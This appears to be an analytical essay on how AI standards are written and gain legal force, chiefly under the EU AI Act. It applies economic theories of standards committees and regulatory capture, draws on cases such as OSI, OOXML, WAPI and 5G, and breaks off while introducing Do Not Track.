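# The Politics and Adequacy of AI Standard-Setting

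## What AI standards are and who writes them

A standard is a published document that sets agreed requirements, methods or definitions. Following one is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. AI standards define terms, describe how to test a system, or list what the company that builds it must do and document. Committees in largely private organisations write most of them, and few people outside those committees read them.

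AI standards matter because legislators rely on them. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help the police. For example, a high-risk system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and standards committees largely work out what that means. Their members therefore decide much of what the law requires in practice. Defenders of this arrangement point out that industry has the technical knowledge and that parliaments are bad at writing test procedures. Critics object that it leaves questions of safety and rights to unelected committees. People on both sides also worry that the committees are too slow for AI, or that their standards will miss its worst dangers.

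### Kinds of standard

An interoperability standard makes products from different makers work together. Mobile phone networks depend on such standards, and the European telecommunications body ETSI has published a data format for exchanging information with AI systems. Getting everyone to use the same format often matters more than which format a committee picks, although the choice matters to a firm with patents in one of the candidates.

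A product standard sets properties that a product must have, or a method for testing whether it has them, such as how hot the handle of a kettle may get or how to score a program that sorts images into classes. A management-system standard applies to the organisation instead. It requires a company to assign responsibilities, keep records, handle complaints and correct its mistakes, but a company can do all of this well and still sell a bad product. The best-known management-system standard is ISO 9001, which covers quality. Its counterpart for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023.

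Safety standards also contain value judgements, even when they look technical. For example, engineers can measure how often a tool that screens job applications rejects suitable people, and whether it does so more often to women than to men. They cannot determine by measurement how large a difference is tolerable, or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. Article 9 of the AI Act requires that the risk remaining after all precautions be "judged to be acceptable", but does not specify a limit. A standards committee can set the limit for everybody, or it can prescribe a procedure by which each company decides for itself, even though the company profits from the product.

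Even the word "risk" is contested. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman that its staff had examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could serve for the AI Act's requirement of a quality management system. They found "foundational differences" in the understanding of risk and in the purpose of the two systems, and ruled the international standard unsuitable. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company will tend to read as uncertainty about its own goals. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The difference is partly one of emphasis, since ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess effects on individuals and society, but it was enough to lead the Europeans to write their own text.

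### The organisations

SC 42 is the AI committee of ISO and IEC, the two worldwide standards organisations whose members are national bodies. The European Commission's rolling plan for standardisation lists terminology, data quality, trustworthiness and risk management among the committee's subjects. CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their joint AI committee, JTC 21, began work in June 2021. Danish Standards runs JTC 21's secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC, JTC 21 adopts suitable international texts, including those of SC 42, and writes others to meet European needs and support European law.

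ETSI, the third body that the EU recognises as a maker of European standards, has had a group working on how to secure AI against attack since 2019. The ITU is the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Its members are governments, but companies also take part. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has concentrated on the ethics of AI, notably in its 7000 series. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a government agency. Its staff wrote the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 after workshops and rounds of public comment, with no vote by national delegations.

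### How a draft becomes a European standard

EN 18286, the first standard to support the AI Act, is a management-system standard for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a way to demonstrate conformity with the Act's quality management requirements in Article 17.

A project starts with a proposal from, for example, a national body, a technical committee, the Commission or a trade association. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026) requires at least five members to commit to taking part. Once a project is adopted, national bodies may not publish standards of their own that would prejudice the common one, a rule known as "standstill".

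Then a working group writes the text. EN 18286 went to JTC 21's Working Group 2, which is convened by Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms. National standards bodies appoint experts to working groups, but the experts serve "in a personal capacity", so an engineer appointed by Germany's DIN formally speaks for neither DIN nor an employer. Experts should still know their country's position, to make the draft less likely to fail later. Organisations with observer status on the parent committee, such as consumer groups and trade unions, may also send experts.

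The national standards bodies, not these experts, decide whether the draft becomes a standard. Each country has one delegation in JTC 21, and the rules require the national bodies to ensure that all affected interests are properly taken into account. A consumer group can argue about a clause in the working group, but to stop the document it has to win over national bodies, country by country.

Before the draft leaves the committee, the chair seeks consensus, which in standards work means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important interest on substantial issues. It does not require unanimity. The chair, who has no vote and must set aside any national viewpoint, judges whether opposition is sustained. If the committee cannot reach consensus, it can still proceed with the support of a majority of its members, provided it records the opposition.

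The public enquiry comes next and lasts 12 weeks. National bodies collect comments at home and cast a first vote, and the committee must decide how to handle each comment. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 went out in October 2025, and the British version, BSI's *BS EN 18286 Artificial intelligence* (2025), is dated 30 October. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is about 55 pages long and has clauses on suppliers, data, changes to systems after release and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights is labelled "informative", which in standards language means that it offers guidance but imposes no requirements.

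If the first vote is favourable and the committee accepts no technical changes, the draft may go straight to publication. Otherwise, members have eight weeks to cast a formal vote, in which they accept or reject the final text as it stands and must justify a no. The vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, so under the eight-week rule it should have opened in mid-April. Germany's national body, DIN (2026), lists a public comment period on the earlier draft that ran until 20 April, so some German comments may have come too late to change anything.

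The threshold depends on which organisation leads the project. EN 18286 went through CEN, where approval needs both of the following, leaving abstentions out:

- at least 55 per cent of the votes cast;
- countries with at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries that voted.

If all 34 member countries vote, at least 19 must vote in favour, and those countries must have a large enough combined population. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members plus 71 per cent of votes weighted by country.

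CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy* explains that a 2022 change in EU law led the two organisations to count such votes twice for standards that the Commission has requested: once for all members and once for "Blue-type" members, essentially the national bodies of the EU and its partners in the European Economic Area. If the Blue-type members approve, the standard passes whatever the full count. If the full membership approves but the Blue-type members do not, the governing technical board discusses the matter, and if there is still no agreement, the Blue-type vote decides. British and Turkish experts can therefore help to write a European AI standard, but their national bodies cannot carry or block it against the EU's. Germany, France and Italy together hold well over 35 per cent of the Blue-type countries' population and could keep a text from reaching the threshold in that count.

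CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, and had published it by the end of that month. National bodies then normally have six months to issue the identical text as a national standard and withdraw anything that conflicts with it. The committee must review the standard within five years.

### How a voluntary document gains force

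Nothing in this procedure obliges a company to do anything. The obligation, or something close to it, comes from outside.

Contracts are the least visible source of pressure to follow a standard. A hospital or ministry that buys AI systems can demand that suppliers hold a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and a supplier that needs the sale will get one. Courts also create pressure, because a judge in a negligence case has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is useful evidence of what careful people in the trade do. That evidence is seldom conclusive. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them, because a whole industry can lag behind what reasonable care requires.

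Citation in law is the strongest route, and the EU has built a system on it. Since 1985, much of its product legislation has stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. The Commission then sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standards bodies. It did so for AI in 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and issued an amended request in 2025. A recital in the regulation that governs this system states that the legal requirements "should be precisely defined" so that the standards bodies do not misinterpret them (European Union, 2012). A law that uses terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk does not obviously meet that condition, and its vagueness leaves more for the standards committee to decide.

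The European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers with JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

When a standard is finished, officials formally review whether it covers the legal requirements, using criteria that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Under these criteria, the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. The last criterion fits poorly with EN 18286, which is entirely about the company's quality management system, although Article 17 of the Act requires such a system.

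If the review goes well, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, making it a harmonised standard with legal effect. EN 18286 gained this effect on 14 October 2026. A provider that follows a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. A provider may prove compliance in some other way, but it then has to make the whole case itself. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission may then keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it. Where standards are missing or deficient, the Commission can write its own technical requirements, known as common specifications.

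The Commission describes a clear division of work in which it checks whether standards fit the law but "is not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". The two tasks are harder to separate than this suggests, because whether a safeguard protects job applicants well enough is a question of both technical content and legal fit.

### The questions for the evidence

Finding out who writes AI standards is harder than it should be. The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, and the Commission has no official statistics on which interests are represented.

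The authority of those who write AI standards is disputed, both in the courts and outside them. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman urged the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The European Commission is itself dissatisfied with how slowly standards bodies work. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports a plan to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, which is still a long time in AI.

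The AI Act can't yet show whether the resulting standards reduce risk. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Until those rules apply, any claim that EN 18286 makes AI safer is a prediction.

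## What economic theory predicts about standards committees

Economists have modelled standards committees since the 1980s, mostly with computers and telephones in mind. Their models, and related work on regulation by political scientists, predict who gets their way in a committee and how long disputes last. These predictions fit safety standards less well, for reasons that matter a good deal for AI.

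### Two firms and one standard

Suppose two firms make equipment that has to work together, and each has its own design. If both use the same design, both make money, but the firm that invented it makes more. If they use different designs, nobody buys anything. The table gives the profits, with Firm 1's first.

| | Firm 2 uses design A | Firm 2 uses design B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses design A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
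| **Firm 1 uses design B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Game theorists call this coordination game the "battle of the sexes". Agreement on either design is stable, because once both firms use A, Firm 2 would drop from 1 to 0 by switching to B alone. But the game gives no reason to expect A rather than B. If the firms choose without talking, and neither has any reason to expect the other to give way, then in equilibrium each picks its own design three times out of four, so they end up with different designs five times out of eight. Each firm earns 0.75 on average, less than the 1 it would get if both used the other firm's design.

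Incompatible standards can also harm other people. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, describe how crews came from as far away as New York to fight the great Baltimore fire but mostly had to stand and watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants.

How hard the firms fight depends on how much more profit each makes if its own design wins (2 in the table). If the difference is close to zero, one meeting will settle the matter. In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) list the usual reasons for a larger difference. A firm may have sold many products built to its old design, have a head start on making the new one, or own patents that everybody else would have to license.

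Firms can also skip the committee and compete in the market to set the standard, as the makers of rival video formats did. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two routes and finds that a committee is more likely to produce a common standard but usually takes longer.

### Why agreement takes so long

Under a consensus rule, each side can wait for the other to concede, which economists call a war of attrition. Firms could pay each other to concede, but standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because competition authorities might object.

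A simplified example shows what determines the delay. Suppose winning is worth 2 million euros more to each firm than conceding, and each month of delay costs each firm 0.1 million in lost sales and staff time. In equilibrium, each firm must be indifferent between conceding now and holding out a little longer. Holding out for another month costs a firm 0.1 million and gains it 2 million if its rival concedes in that month. The cost equals the expected gain if the rival concedes at a rate of 0.05 a month, since 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. Both firms concede at this rate, so their combined rate is 0.1 a month and the expected delay is 10 months.

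More generally, if the prize is *V* and a month's delay costs each side *c*, the expected delay is *V*/(2*c*) months. Doubling the prize to 4 million therefore doubles the expected delay to 20 months. Individual disputes vary widely around these averages. Even with the smaller prize, about one in seven would still be open after 20 months.

The firms also spend as much on the fight as the prize is worth. In 10 months each side spends 1 million, which is the value of an even chance of winning 2 million. They would have done better to settle the dispute by coin toss on the first day. Raising the cost of delay doesn't help them, because at 0.2 million a month the dispute lasts half as long and costs the same.

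*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) adds differences in quality between the proposals, which the simplified case leaves out. In its model, each firm knows how good its own proposal is but not how good its rival's is. A firm with a good proposal has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer, and in the symmetric equilibrium the better proposal always wins. A coin toss would avoid the delay, but the delay is how the committee finds out which proposal is better.

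The length of the delay depends on vested interest, defined as (*W* − *L*)/*L*, where *W* is the winner's share of the standard's value and *L* is the loser's. If the shares are equal, both firms want the better proposal to win and there is no delay. Vested interest is 1 if the winner gets twice as much as the loser and 2 if the winner gets three times as much, and the delay is twice as long in the second case. The process does worst when both proposals are good, because the firms then wait longest for the smallest improvement.

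Farrell and Simcoe find that when vested interest is strong, it can be better to let a neutral party end the contest, even one who knows nothing about the proposals and picks at random. Ideally, the neutral party waits a while before deciding so that weak proposals drop out. Rules that limit what patent owners may charge also shorten the contest, as does starting before firms have invested in rival designs. Holding more meetings probably won't, since the pace depends on the bargaining. The neutral party could be a government agency that will choose by a fixed date unless the industry reaches consensus first. The European Commission's power to write common specifications is a rough equivalent, although the Commission would write its own text instead of picking one of the drafts.

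I would not lean too heavily on the result that the best proposal wins.

 

A firm can hold out because it is rich as easily as because its design is good, and Farrell and Simcoe note that the process may favour large firms, which are often less eager for a standard than small ones. The model also gives each side a veto, whereas CEN committees can overrule a minority, so it fits best where opponents can gather enough national votes to block a text. Work on internet standards slowed as the internet became commercial, which gives some support to the model's link between stakes and delay.

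### Looking for a friendlier committee

A firm that expects trouble in one organisation can try another. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole's *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* treats a standards body as a certifier. Users can't judge a technology themselves, so they rely on the body's endorsement, and they discount it if the body is too close to the technology's owner. The owner therefore picks the friendliest body that users will still believe. An owner with a strong technology can choose a friendly body, but an owner with a weak one has to go to a stricter body and offer concessions, such as free use of its patents.

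Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested this on nearly 60 standards bodies. Bodies that leaned towards technology owners did ask for fewer concessions, and the pattern was clearer in fields with many competing bodies. This evidence concerns patent rules and where firms go first. It is easy to imagine firms moving to another body after losing, but the study doesn't show that. Farrell and Simcoe describe an IEEE committee on short-range wireless that disbanded after three years because two factions, each with its own consortium, could not agree.

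### Capture, and how to prove it

Unlike the models so far, which cover conflicts among firms, capture theory is about conflicts between firms and everyone else. George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that regulation is, as a rule, acquired by the industry and "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

His explanation is that each company that gains from a rule has far more at stake than each consumer who loses. A rule that costs each of a hundred million consumers one dollar a year can bring ten companies ten million dollars each. The companies will hire lobbyists, but no consumer will spend an afternoon learning about the rule to save a dollar. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups with little.

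Taking part in standards committees also costs money, since members pay for travel and staff time. Farrell and Simcoe cite a 2002 estimate of 50,000 dollars a year per standards organisation for a medium to large company that merely uses the technology. Hewlett-Packard and Sun Microsystems each belonged to more than 150 such organisations in 2003. Few consumer groups could afford even a small part of that participation.

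Stigler also predicted that an established industry will often ask for rules that keep newcomers out rather than for cash, because cash attracts newcomers who want a share of it. His examples include American aviation, where the regulator had not let in a new major airline since 1938. For AI, this suggests watching for standards that require extensive paperwork, because a large company can spread the cost over many sales and a start-up cannot. But the biggest firms don't always get the most. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 per cent, because small firms had votes and sympathy.

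Stigler's own statistical results were mixed. Farm trucks, railway competition and road quality helped explain the weight limits that American states set for trucks. But in his analysis of when states began to license eleven occupations, more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were "not robust".

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, have a more basic complaint. Stigler inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects: find out who gained, and you know whom it was for. But every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. They want a claim of capture to meet three conditions:

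- It sets out what the public interest requires, in a form that others could show to be wrong.
- It shows that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
- It shows that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high bar will miss some real cases. They think careless accusations are the more common mistake. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off scrapping the regulation or replacing it entirely, from weak capture, where industry influence makes a regulation worse but still better than nothing.

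The test for capture is hard to apply to a standards committee. Capture normally means that an industry has won over a regulator who was supposed to be independent, but the industry's engineers are meant to help write standards, so their presence proves little by itself. Better evidence would be that the committee removed a safeguard from an early draft after companies objected, without recording a good technical reason.

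### Why some countries do better than others

Influence also varies between countries. Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how early a country's firms hear about a project and whether the country can agree on one position, rather than to national power. Timing matters because ISO and IEC settle the main features of a standard early, and their rules make it hard to reopen a point later. They also work through national delegations, and a delegation that contradicts itself is easy to ignore.

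European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, which passes news down and collects views. The United States has several hundred organisations that write standards, many of which compete and treat information as something to sell to members. The European system fits ISO better, though neither was designed with ISO in mind.

Büthe and Mattli tested this with a survey in 2001 and 2002, which drew 1,385 responses from firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm could affect the content, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a coming standard that concerned them, compared with less than 70 per cent of American firms. Proposed standards also differed from existing practice more often for American firms than for European ones. Firms on both sides of the Atlantic rarely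 asked their governments to step in.

*The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), by the same two researchers, reports that American interests tend to prevail in international accounting standards, where American institutions are better organised. If economic power decided everything, the United States should not do well in accounting and badly in the other field.

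The theory seems to me the most convincing of those covered here, but the survey is old and looked at industries such as chemicals and steel, not software. The survey also doesn't rule out another explanation.

Each country has one vote in the final stages at ISO, so some of Europe's advantage may come from having many countries.

### What changes when the standard is about safety

The coordination game includes only the two firms' payoffs. Suppose that both firms sell software that screens job applicants, and that the committee must choose between a strict test for bias and a lax one. The strict test costs each firm 2 million euros a year more but spares applicants 10 million in harm, so society gains 6 million overall. Both firms still prefer the lax test, and if they are the only people in the room, they will agree on it at the first meeting, which is why quick agreement on a safety standard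 can be a bad sign.

In the war of attrition, the better proposal wins because its sponsor gains more from winning and so holds out longer. This result also fails if "better" means safer for people who never buy the product, because the sponsor then gains nothing extra and has no reason to hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe judge the process by what the participants get, and they acknowledge that the interests of users outside the committee may differ.

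Firms also have more reason to replace a bad interoperability standard than a bad safety standard. If a standard for phone networks is bad, calls fail, customers complain and firms look for an alternative. A firm that adopts a weak safety standard still has a working product, and its costs are lower. If it sells software for screening job applicants, the employer who buys it may never learn which good candidates the software rejected. The firm's product also works whether or not competitors adopt the same safeguards. If the law presumes that products meeting the weak standard comply with its requirements, firms have even more reason to follow that standard.

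Firms sometimes have reasons to support strict standards. Lawsuits and scandals can make a weak standard expensive, and a firm that already has good safeguards may want a strict standard to burden its rivals. The second motive also comes from Stigler, and it means that self-interest can make a standard too demanding as well as too lax.

Farrell and Simcoe also assume that both firms prefer either standard to none. A company facing a new safety law might prefer to have no standard if it expects legislators to postpone the law until standards are ready. Each month of delay then saves it money, so it has no reason to concede. Once the law applies whether or not standards are ready, the incentive reverses, because without a standard the company can't rely on the presumption of conformity.

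### What to look for

If these theories are right, concentrated interests should dominate AI standards committees. Large developers and their consultants should hold many of the seats and, more tellingly, be present when the first drafts are written. It would count against the prediction if a trade union or consumer group obtained changes that cost the leading companies money.

High stakes should slow agreement, but mainly where influential members disagree. If a clause would cost every company the same, members may quickly agree to a weak or vague version. Slow progress alone doesn't show that high stakes are the cause, since hard technical problems also take time. The best test would compare disputes of similar technical difficulty but with different amounts of money at stake.

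Economic theory predicts that companies that lose in one standards forum will move to another. A company that loses in JTC 21 can try SC 42, the IEEE, an industry consortium or the legislature. How much it gains by moving depends on the law. In the EU, a rival text is of little use to the company unless one of the three recognised European standards bodies adopts it. Where the law designates no particular forum, moving is easier and should happen more often.

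## Lessons from telecommunications and internet standards

Arguments about AI standards often draw on the history of computer networks. For example, *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) takes lessons for AI from four case studies, including telecommunications and the architecture of the internet. Five disputes from this history are especially well known, and people cite each to support a claim about how AI standards will turn out.

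Famous disputes are a biased sample, because a dispute usually becomes famous when it is unusually bitter or somebody loses badly. In a press release on one of these five disputes, ISO (2008) said it had more than 17,000 standards, and most of those never made the news. The cases can show that a company is able to pack a committee, for example, but not how common this is. Much of the testimony also comes from people who took part in the disputes.

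### OSI and TCP/IP

Computers on a network follow protocols, which are agreed rules for formatting and delivering messages. In 1977, British industry representatives proposed that ISO write an open set of protocols to connect machines of any make. The project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), won the support of most large computer companies and of governments in Europe, North America and Asia. But OSI lost to TCP/IP, a pair of protocols from a small community of researchers working for the US Defense Department. The internet still runs on TCP/IP.

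The usual lesson is that formal committees are too slow for a fast-moving technology, and that the engineers who build AI systems should set the standards. The claim about committees holds up well. *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013), by the historian Andrew Russell, describes a networking project that anyone with an interest to protect could join. Delegates argued over whether a text should read "you will comply" or "you should comply". Telephone engineers wanted the network to set up a connection before any data moved, as in a phone call, while computer scientists wanted to send each packet separately. The committee included both designs, which made the standard larger and more complicated. One member of the US delegation recalled that IBM, which had its own network design to sell, played the quarrelling delegates "like a violin". ISO published the basic model in 1984, seven years after the project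 was proposed, and most of the individual protocols came later still. In 1989 an OSI supporter got a standing ovation for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?"

The second half of the moral is weaker, because the engineers behind TCP/IP had help that most committees lack. Vint Cerf, one of its two main designers, chaired an international group that agreed on a protocol in 1975 and submitted it to the body that later became the ITU's standards arm. Telephone engineers dominated that body and rejected the proposal as too risky. Cerf resigned as chair and moved to ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where he mostly had to persuade contractors. Economic theory predicts this kind of move to a friendlier forum.

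ARPA then paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the older protocol on its network, so contractors had to switch or lose their connection. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan summarises a later book by Russell as arguing that the internet's designers had only one customer to satisfy. A consortium of competing AI companies would have no single customer to satisfy, and might argue for as long as the OSI delegates did.

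OSI failed despite official backing. In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers from August 1990, but NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) dropped the requirement and let agencies choose internet protocols. This is at most a limited warning to the EU, which also gives committee standards the support of law. An agency that preferred TCP/IP could buy a network that worked, whereas a company that ignores the AI Act's harmonised standards still has to satisfy the Act.

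Historians and participants also disagree about why OSI lost. In a mailing-list thread on Russell's article, also titled *OSI*, the engineer Noel Chiappa (2013) found the history largely accurate but too focused on the standards process. He gave more weight to TCP/IP's head start, since people want to join the network that already has the most users. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) credits private firms such as Cisco and 3Com, which most accounts had overlooked. In the thread on Russell's article, Dave Crocker (2013), who helped run the internet's standards process in 1992, called Russell's account of a revolt that year "a gross mischaracterization".

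Russell's first article on the subject, in 2006, presented OSI mainly as what the internet's designers wanted to avoid. He changed his mind after OSI veterans wrote to him with their side of the story, and he interviewed them for a more balanced version.

### OOXML

ISO and IEC can fast-track specifications that the information technology industry has already developed, which should avoid delays like OSI's. Microsoft's Office Open XML (OOXML), the format behind Word's .docx files, took this route. ISO already had a standard for office documents, OpenDocument, which IBM and other rivals of Microsoft supported. Approval mattered commercially because some governments wanted to store documents only in formats that were international standards. Microsoft gave its specification to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it and submitted it to ISO and IEC in December 2006.

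A fast-track text passed if at least two thirds of the participating members that voted supported it and no more than a quarter of all national votes were negative. Office Open XML (OOXML) failed both tests in September 2007 and passed both in March 2008. *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* gives the participating members' tally for 2007, and Mara (2008), in *Office Open XML Officially Approved As International Standard*, gives the tally for 2008.

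| | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 17 | 24 |
| Against | 15 | 8 |
| Abstained | 9 | 9 |
| Share in favour, without abstentions | 53% | 75% |

Abstentions don't count, so a campaign can raise its share of the vote by persuading opponents to abstain. OOXML would have reached two thirds in 2007 with no new supporters if seven of its 15 opponents had abstained. In 2008, its share would have fallen below two thirds if only three countries had switched from yes to no.

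Between the two counts, delegates met in Geneva for five days to deal with 3,500 comments. Removing duplicates left just over 1,000 issues. Eight hours of meetings a day would have allowed less than two and a half minutes for each, so the delegates discussed the priority issues and voted on the rest.

The complaints about packing centre on Sweden. *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (The Local, 2007) reports that most members of the Swedish working group had been likely to reject OOXML, but that companies could join at the last minute for 15,000 kronor plus a general membership fee. *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (BetaNews, 2007) reports that 23 new members joined, some only a day before the vote, and the group voted yes. At the rate for small companies, the 23 seats cost about 50,000 dollars in total. After an outcry, the Swedish standards body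 declared the vote invalid and abstained.

Microsoft's *Open XML* (2007) admits that an employee asked two partners to join the Swedish standards body and mentioned marketing activities and extra support in the same email. It adds that he withdrew the email within hours, that IBM had been recruiting partners to vote no, and that Google had also joined late. None of this broke the Swedish body's membership rules.

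Countries did something similar. Andrew Updegrove (2007), in *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34*, counted 11 countries that became full participants in SC 34, the committee for document formats, shortly before the 2007 ballot closed. Updegrove, a critic of OOXML, reports that almost all of them voted for the format and that most then ignored the committee's other work. SC 34 ballots needed replies from half the members to count, and at the end of September only 7 of 38 had answered one that needed 20. A reader replied that two of the three failed ballots would have failed even without the new members.

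The OOXML case shows that packing a national committee was cheap and that the rules allowed it, but not that packing decided the result. It therefore only partly supports the critics' wider claim that a company with enough money can buy the outcome of a standards vote, and that AI companies could do the same. Sweden's yes vote never counted, Microsoft lost the 2007 ballot, and the text had changed by 2008. Some late arrivals also didn't stay on Microsoft's side. Venezuela upgraded its membership and voted yes in 2007, then joined Brazil, India and South Africa in appealing against the approval. The appeals failed, according to ThomasNet's *ISO and IEC Members approve publishing of Open XML standard*.

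The case only partly passes Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. Microsoft's intention is well documented, but people disagreed about what the public interest required. Critics thought one document standard was enough, while European officials had encouraged Microsoft in 2004 to consider submitting its formats to a standards body.

A company would find it harder to get a European AI standard approved with the votes of small countries than an ISO standard, because CEN also weights votes by population. For the same reason, packing a large country's national committee with supporters would be more effective at CEN.

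### WAPI

In May 2003 the Chinese government announced that WAPI, a disputed security standard for wireless networks, would become compulsory for wireless equipment sold in the country. It later set the date for June 2004. The standard relied on an encryption algorithm that the government kept secret, and foreign manufacturers could use it only through agreements with designated Chinese companies, which were often their competitors.

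American companies asked their government for help. In March 2004 the State Department, the Commerce Department and the US Trade Representative (USTR) sent a joint letter to two Chinese vice premiers, according to a timeline published by ANSI, the American national standards body. The following month, according to USTR, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely and to take part in international standards work on wireless encryption.

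China then took WAPI to ISO, where it competed with 802.11i, a security standard from the IEEE that was already well established in the market. In the March 2006 ballot, 86 per cent of members supported 802.11i and 22 per cent supported WAPI. According to InformationWeek, some members objected that China had developed WAPI in a relatively closed process, had not disclosed the algorithms, and had made it incompatible with existing equipment. Some also complained of intense lobbying.

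China's delegation had blamed "international monopoly forces" for blocking WAPI at an earlier meeting, according to China Daily (2005). InformationWeek's *China Group Claims 'Conspiracy' Behind WLAN Security-Standard Defeat* reports that after the vote, a Chinese standards group accused Intel and the IEEE of a conspiracy and said it had 49 pieces of evidence. China's representatives walked out of the appeal meeting in June 2006 (Route Fifty, *More WiFi*, 2006).

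ISO rejected WAPI, China's wireless security standard, for reasons that are hard to separate. WAPI used a secret algorithm, which was a good technical reason to vote no, and it had an established rival, which was a good commercial reason. American pressure had also removed China's mandate for WAPI two years before the vote. The rejection sometimes reassures people who fear that a government will force its own AI standards on the world, but with several possible causes, it is weak evidence that such an attempt would fail.

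China partly succeeded with WAPI despite its defeat at ISO. In 2009 its industry ministry told American officials that it would approve phones with Wi-Fi only if they also supported WAPI. The United States objected in the WTO's *Transitional Review Mechanism Pursuant to Section 18* (2009) that no published rule contained this requirement. World trade rules encourage governments to base technical regulations on international standards, so a defeat at ISO is something of a disadvantage. Even so, a country with a large market can require its own AI standard at home without ISO's approval.

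### 5G and New IP

China promoted its own technology for third-generation mobile phones, but few other countries adopted it. Chinese companies had more success with 5G, when they worked on a shared standard within 3GPP, a partnership of regional standards organisations that writes the specifications for mobile networks. Companies send their own engineers to 3GPP and can vote there.

Huawei's best-known success came in November 2016, when 3GPP was choosing methods to correct transmission errors. Huawei favoured polar codes, invented by the Turkish engineer Erdal Arıkan. Qualcomm and many others preferred an older method, LDPC. The meeting chose LDPC for the channel that carries users' data and polar codes for the channel that carries control messages. Chinese companies had not all voted the same way. In 2018, Chinese internet users attacked Lenovo for supporting LDPC at an earlier stage, and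 its founder had to defend the company in public.

Huawei ranks first in several counts of 5G patents. Such counts are a poor measure of influence because companies declare their own patents essential to the standard, and ETSI, which keeps the main register, doesn't check the declarations. American policy may have helped Huawei. After the United States restricted exports to the company in May 2019, some American engineers said little in meetings that Huawei attended because they feared that a technical discussion would break the rules. The Commerce Department didn't clarify the rules for standards work until June 2020.

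Huawei was less successful with "New IP". In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU study a new design for the internet's basic protocol. They argued that future uses such as holograms and remote surgery would need guaranteed delivery times. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the existing protocols, replied that it saw no need for a new design and that the ITU would duplicate its work. Several Western governments and internet organisations also feared that New IP would give states and network operators more control over users. The ITU did not adopt the proposal, but parts of it have reappeared in narrower ones.

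People who warn that China will dominate AI standards cite both episodes, but the two support different conclusions. Huawei gained influence in 5G by investing in research and sending engineers to meetings for years, and it still had to compromise. That influence helped little in another organisation, where Huawei asked others to replace a system that already worked for them. Neither dispute had much to do with safety, so they are better evidence about who will profit from AI standards than about how strict those standards will be.

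### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a browser setting that let people ask websites not to follow their activity across the web. It was technically trivial, since the browser only had to add a short signal to each page request. In 2011, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, set up a working group to define the signal and how websites should respond to it.

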